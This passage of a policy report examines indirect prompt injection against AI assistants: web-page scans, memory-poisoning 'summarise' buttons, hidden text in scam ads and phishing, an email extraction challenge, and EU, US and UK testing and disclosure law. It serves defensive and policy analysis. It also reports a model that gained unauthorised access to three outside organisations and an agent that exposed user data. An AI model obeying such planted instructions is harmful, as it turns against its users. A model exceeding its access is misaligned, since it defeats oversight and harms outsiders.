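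*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from October 2025, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their aims. An injection can have more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
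| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

Only 13 injections were designed to extract data, and nine of those targeted the AI system's instructions rather than information about a user. Website operators placed about 78% of the injections, while just 1.4% were in comments and similar posts, where Brave had hidden its attack on Comet. Around two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This pattern looks more like a dispute between website owners and AI companies than a surge in crime.

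To see whether the injections worked, the researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presented in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models such as GPT followed it in 5 of 800 runs. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of runs where they received the page as plain text. Some of the other low rates are misleading, because models often couldn't process a page's full code and gave no usable answer. The models also had no accounts or tools to misuse, so the experiment measured how often they obeyed the instruction but not what damage that could cause.

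These scans miss a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including email. A search for known English phrases won't find a disguised or foreign-language attack, and a criminal can show the hostile version of a page only to AI agents. The scans also don't measure how many injections succeeded against real users.

### Attacks in email, advertising and memory

Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all meant to alter an assistant's memory, in links from 60 days of email traffic. Many were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking the button produced the summary but also told the assistant to favour the company in later conversations. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and some were in health or finance, where biased advice can do serious harm. Microsoft also found free software that adds such buttons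 to a website. It reported that results varied between assistants and over time, but not how many people clicked or how often the manipulation worked.

Other attempts are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported case of its kind. It wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising prompt injection, but also that it knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. The second statement deserves as much attention as the first, especially since Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks.

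Criminals seem to be taking more interest in attacking AI assistants. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they were developing tools to attack AI agents. In October the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to fool both the reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Email scammers can easily add hidden text, so the technique may spread even if it rarely works.

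### Harm without an attacker

Assistants can also harm people when no attacker is involved, and in these cases it matters who established the facts. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The ruling is an official finding of harm, but the harm was small and came from a customer service chatbot that could only reply to messages.

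A company's own review can be good evidence of a fault without proving that the fault harmed anyone. In its review of the flattering ChatGPT update, for instance, OpenAI acknowledged a risk to people's mental health but didn't establish that the update had injured any particular user. A press report is weaker evidence than a company review when the company hasn't published its own account. Tangermann mentions a March 2026 report in The Information that an AI agent inside Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people without permission to see it. The claims in a lawsuit, however detailed, are allegations until a court rules on them.

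### What incident databases count

Incident databases are supposed to collect these reports, but they depend on what others have already published. The OECD's AI incident monitor works from news articles, and an AI system writes the summaries. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies involved at "over 50". Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the OECD's figure is probably based on the number of prompts.

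The monitor also counts harmless demonstrations, such as NeuralTrust's on Atlas, so a rise in entries may only mean that journalists are writing more about AI. These databases are useful for finding cases, but they measure harm poorly.

Incentives also affect which attacks become public. Security companies publish to attract customers and researchers publish to get credit, while companies that have suffered an attack usually prefer to keep quiet. The public knows Meta's figure because Meta had to file breach notices with state officials. There is no comparable source of reports from people whose browser agent followed instructions on a hostile web page.

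Many of those people wouldn't report anything because they wouldn't know that anything had happened. Losing an Instagram account is hard to miss, but the cause may still be unclear. When Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, found her password changed, she couldn't tell whether the cause was a hacking attempt or a fault in Meta's account system.

A hijacked browser agent leaves fewer signs. It uses its owner's login, so in the email provider's records the theft looks like the owner forwarding a message. If a thief later uses the information, the victim will probably blame an old data breach or an ordinary phishing email. Changes to an assistant's memory are even harder to notice. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief signs a contract worth millions on an assistant's advice, having forgotten clicking a button weeks earlier that altered its memory. Microsoft wrote that users wouldn't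 know how to check for such changes, though it told them where to look in the same post.

### Why there are so few confirmed victims

One explanation is that the defences work. In an experiment by the software developer Fernando Irarrázaval, more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to his AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret file. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported that nobody succeeded, even though he had added only a few lines of security instructions. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and he suspected that a weaker model would have done worse.

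None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, but they were far from independent, with one person sending 20 variations in four minutes. The rule of three, which would otherwise put the true success rate below 0.05%, therefore doesn't apply. Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails, so attackers had to overcome that instruction too and learned almost nothing from their failures. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. The result is encouraging about attacks by amateurs who get no feedback, but it is much weaker evidence that the assistant would resist an attacker who can adapt to its responses.

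The other explanation is that attackers have had little reason to try. Google takes roughly this view of the past, when prompt injection seemed exotic and difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often couldn't reliably carry out the attacker's instructions. Attackers can also keep using ordinary phishing, which still works.

A rough calculation favours this explanation, at least for web pages. Suppose 10 million people use an assistant that reads 20 pages a day for each of them, or 200 million pages in all. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and 13 in 15,387 injections seek data, the number of data-stealing injections the assistant meets each day is about

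200,000,000 / 124,000 × 13 / 15,387 ≈ 1.4.

Even if every one of these attacks worked, there would be only about 500 victims a year among 10 million users, and most might never find out. If 0.6% worked, as with the commercial models in the summarising experiment, there would be about three. There would be few confirmed victims whether the defences were excellent or useless, so the low count is very weak evidence of how well they work.

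The calculation leaves out email, social media, fraudulent payments and attacks aimed at a particular person, all of which could be more dangerous than a random web page. It also assumes that people visit average pages, but injections are rarer on the most popular sites.

The defences still deserve some credit for stopping crude injections, but the same models did far worse once Perplexity's researchers had the injections rewritten. Criminals could improve their injections in the same way when the rewards justify the effort. The Instagram thefts show how quickly criminals act when an attack is easy and the accounts are valuable.

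Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and criminals can use AI to automate their work. The companies that run the assistants are in the best position to track this, because they can count the injections their classifiers block and look for the ones that got through. Google wrote that it can neutralise threats before they reach users, but didn't say how many it had stopped or missed.

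## What companies disclose and what the law requires

Most companies that sell AI agents publish much less about safety than Anthropic or OpenAI does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no public internal safety results for 25 of 30 prominent agents, and no public information about outside testing for 23. A European law will require more security testing from December 2027, but companies will be able to keep most of the results private.

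### How the index works

The researchers started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30 that could do most of a task alone, were open to the public, and either attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, 13 were platforms for business tasks, and five operated a browser, phone or computer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using documents, websites and demonstrations available by 31 December 2025, and a second person checked every entry. They didn't test the agents.

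Eight of the fields covered safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of those entries. Browser agents were missing 60% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields.

Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The silence is slightly suspicious, because a company with good test results could easily have mentioned them, but many companies ignore emails from academics.

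The index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something didn't exist. A test may have taken place even if no document about it is public. The entry for Comet's outside testing, for example, was blank only because Trail of Bits hadn't yet published its audit. The 23 agents are therefore those whose outside testing, if any, wasn't public.

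The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". That is fair, but the AI Agent Index can't show whether testing lags too. The index is also a year old. Its website still presented the 2025 edition in June 2026, and no newer one appears to have followed. Anthropic, for one, has since published detailed browser results.

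### Why a model's system card doesn't cover the product

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others had, at best, a card for the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that model cards may give regulators and buyers false assurance, because an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules.

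Products that run the same model share its system card but can carry different risks. Permissions are the simplest example. Firefox's assistant could summarise a page but not type into it, while Claude in Chrome could do both. If both ran the same model, the same prompt injection might spoil a summary in Firefox but steal an email in Chrome.

A test in a fresh conversation can't detect risks that come from an assistant's memory. An instruction planted by a web page on Monday may affect how the assistant answers an email on Friday, perhaps on another device. Tests without connected apps can also miss flaws, such as the one Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research when it was connected to Gmail.

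A product can also be safer than the model it uses. Anthropic's browser safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, so a reader who saw only the rate for the model without safeguards would greatly overestimate how often attacks on the product succeed.

A system card for one product may be poor evidence about another. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it cited the system card for ChatGPT Agent. That card covers an agent that works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, whereas Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser.

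### How the Cyber Resilience Act classifies assistants

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software that companies supply in the EU, including products they give away as part of their business. Most products fall into a default class. The act lists riskier ones as "important" (class I or II) and a few, such as smartcards, as "critical".

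Browsers, operating systems and password managers are all in class I. The only assistants on the list are "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", also in class I. The list has no general category for AI assistants, so how an assistant is treated depends largely on the product that contains it. The act doesn't name individual products, so the table is an interpretation of its text.

| Product | Likely treatment | Reason |
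|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini, Comet | Important, class I | They are browsers |
| Windows with Copilot, iOS with Siri | Important, class I | They are operating systems |
| Assistant in a smart speaker | Important, class I | The list includes smart home assistants |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Probably default | It adds to a browser but isn't one |
| Chatbot used only through a website | Probably not covered | The act covers online services only as part of a product |

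Adding an assistant doesn't take a browser out of class I. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the categories in more detail. Its introduction, reproduced by the Norwegian site Europalov, gives the example of an operating system that includes a calculator, which still counts as an operating system.

Including a browser in a news app doesn't make the app an important product, although the maker must show that the whole app meets the security requirements. As a browser, Atlas would have been in class I. Its replacements, a desktop app and a Chrome extension, aren't clearly browsers under these rules, so a more capable agent might face a lighter assessment than Atlas would have.

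The act also covers a company's own servers when the product needs them to work. If another company owns the servers and the model, the product's maker must still take care that they don't compromise the product's security. For example, Perplexity couldn't ignore a weakness in Comet just because another company had trained the model.

### Who has to check the product

The manufacturer of a default-class product can assess the product itself before sale and declare that it complies. The manufacturer of a class I product can do the same only if it has fully applied recognised European standards or an equivalent. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the product or approve the manufacturer's quality system. Class II products, such as firewalls, always need outside assessment or a suitable security certificate.

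Most of the standards don't exist yet. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a set of general principles in November 2026. More than 30 standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular products. Browser makers such as Google and Perplexity can assess their own browsers if the browser standard is ready by December 2027. Otherwise, they will need outside assessors. Finishing the standard on time would make the rules clearer but could reduce independent testing.

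Makers of open-source products in class I can assess their own products even without a standard if they publish the technical documentation. This would help outside researchers, who would get the risk assessment and test reports. For other products, the manufacturer keeps the documentation for the authorities, and an outside assessor may publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees. If researchers repeated the AI Agent Index in 2028, they might find just as many blank entries, even for products that had passed every required test.

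### What the security requirements mean for an assistant

Manufacturers must release products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also limit the data a product processes, protect it from unauthorised access and test security regularly. The first version of Microsoft's Recall would have had great difficulty meeting these requirements.

The rule is harder to apply to prompt injection. The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Every browser agent has such a vulnerability, so a literal reading of the rule would keep them all off the market. But each manufacturer applies the requirements based on its own risk assessment, which probably allows some remaining risk. The act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so standards bodies or the courts will have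 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Another provision lets a company release unfinished software, such as a beta, that doesn't comply, but only for testing, for a limited period and with a visible warning. Labeling an assistant a beta indefinitely is therefore unlikely to exempt it. Anthropic's pilot with 1,000 users would fit these conditions fairly well. Google's auto browse fits them badly, because Google has sold access to it as part of a subscription for more than ten months while calling it "experimental".

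The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, a date the European Commission confirmed in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless the company makes a "substantial modification", a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Adding an agent to an ordinary browser would probably count, but replacing the agent's model might not, although the results for Claude show how much a new model can change the risk.

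### The duty to report attacks

One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The online reporting platform was live by 14 September, according to Markovic (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

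The deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the problem. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets them out:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours |
| General information and first assessment | 72 hours |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
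| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour report |

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA. The company must also inform affected users. This duty covers older products too, so it applies to every browser and operating system now on sale in the EU.

The duty to report actively exploited flaws wouldn't have covered most of the flaws researchers have found in assistants. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. EchoLeak and the attacks through Gemini's notifications were proofs of concept, so Microsoft and Google wouldn't have had to report them as exploited flaws.

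The 24-hour deadline also does little when a company is slow to notice an attack. Under a rule like this one, Meta's 24 hours to report the Instagram account thefts would have started on the 44th day, and a company with no monitoring might never have anything to report.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, though they can wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. This should prevent some disputes like the one between SquareX and Perplexity over a silent update to Comet.

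### What the AI Act requires of model and product makers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. A company that makes a general-purpose model must document it and give product makers the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act, its maker must also test it with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

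EU rules mainly require a company that makes an assistant to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that the transparency rules would start on 2 August 2026. Stricter duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, but an assistant that sorts email and books restaurants normally isn't considered high-risk.

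OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make both models and products, but when Perplexity runs Comet on Anthropic's Claude, the duties are split between the two companies, and neither is clearly required to test for prompt injection. Anthropic's tests under the AI Act concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Perplexity's main duty is to tell people that they are using AI. The Cyber Resilience Act should close much of this gap, but not until the end of 2027.

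The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first cases concern accidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their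 models.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were running closed tests and never intended the models to reach anyone else. But Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, whatever the testers intended. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale.

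The second reading seems better for the public, since an outsider suffers the same harm whether or not the model has been released. But the wording was probably written with planned trials in mind, so the companies have a serious argument. An answer may come soon, as the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

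The dispute matters less for assistants than it first appears, because the exemption concerns what a company does during a test. The company must still have evaluated a systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on sale.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal law appears to require a company to test an AI assistant before release. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims about security, and state laws require companies to report many data breaches. A California law signed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report on new frontier models. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without publishing an attack success rate for its browser agent.

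British law is a little more specific about devices. Since April 2024, makers of phones, smart speakers and other connected products have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. These rules don't cover browsers supplied as separate software, and they don't require tests for prompt injection. Data protection law requires companies to keep personal data secure and to report serious breaches, usually within 72 hours.

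Testing by government institutes is mostly voluntary in both the US and the UK. CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies for early access, and they can't stop a release if they need more time or dislike a result. The voluntary system has still produced some of the best evidence about assistants, including the results of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI might have been less willing to share unreleased safeguards with an institute that could fine it.

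But companies choose whether to take part, and the careless ones have the most reason to refuse. Neither institute appears to have published a test of Comet, Siri AI or Chrome's auto browse. A legal right to test any assistant with more than, say, a million users would remove the companies' choice without requiring the institutes to examine every small product.

### The case against mandatory testing

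Mandatory testing could delay security fixes, which is the best argument against it. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. If the law had required a new 20-business-day evaluation before any change, users would have been exposed for about 20 times as long. A law can avoid this by exempting urgent fixes and requiring new tests only for major changes. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where they can.

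Companies can also object that official tests would go out of date. A certificate based on Anthropic's November 2025 results would have been misleading within months. Developers would also train their products to pass the tests. These problems are a good argument against writing a fixed set of attacks into law, but a much weaker one against requiring tests by outsiders who invent new attacks each time.

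A thorough test costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or ten million, so cost is a fair concern for small companies, although Perplexity could have afforded the test. The EU act requires lower assessment fees for smaller firms, and lawmakers could also exempt products until they reach a certain number of users.

Strict rules may also lead companies to withhold products. Siri AI is still missing from European iPhones because of a dispute over a different law, so people there who would benefit from it go without. That loss has to be weighed against the harm that testing would prevent, which is hard to estimate while so few victims are confirmed.

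AI companies no longer agree on how fast to develop the technology. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Their comments concerned the most advanced models, though, and OpenAI's lobbying against mandatory audits is at odds with its leader's support for a pause.

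A requirement to publish results would answer several of these objections. Companies could keep their release dates and choose their own methods, but they would have to publish the attack success rate for the finished product, with its safeguards on and off, and state how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic already publishes most of this for its Chrome extension, so Google, Microsoft and Apple should be able to do the same. Companies might choose easy attacks to get a good figure, so an outside tester should be able to repeat the test with harder ones.
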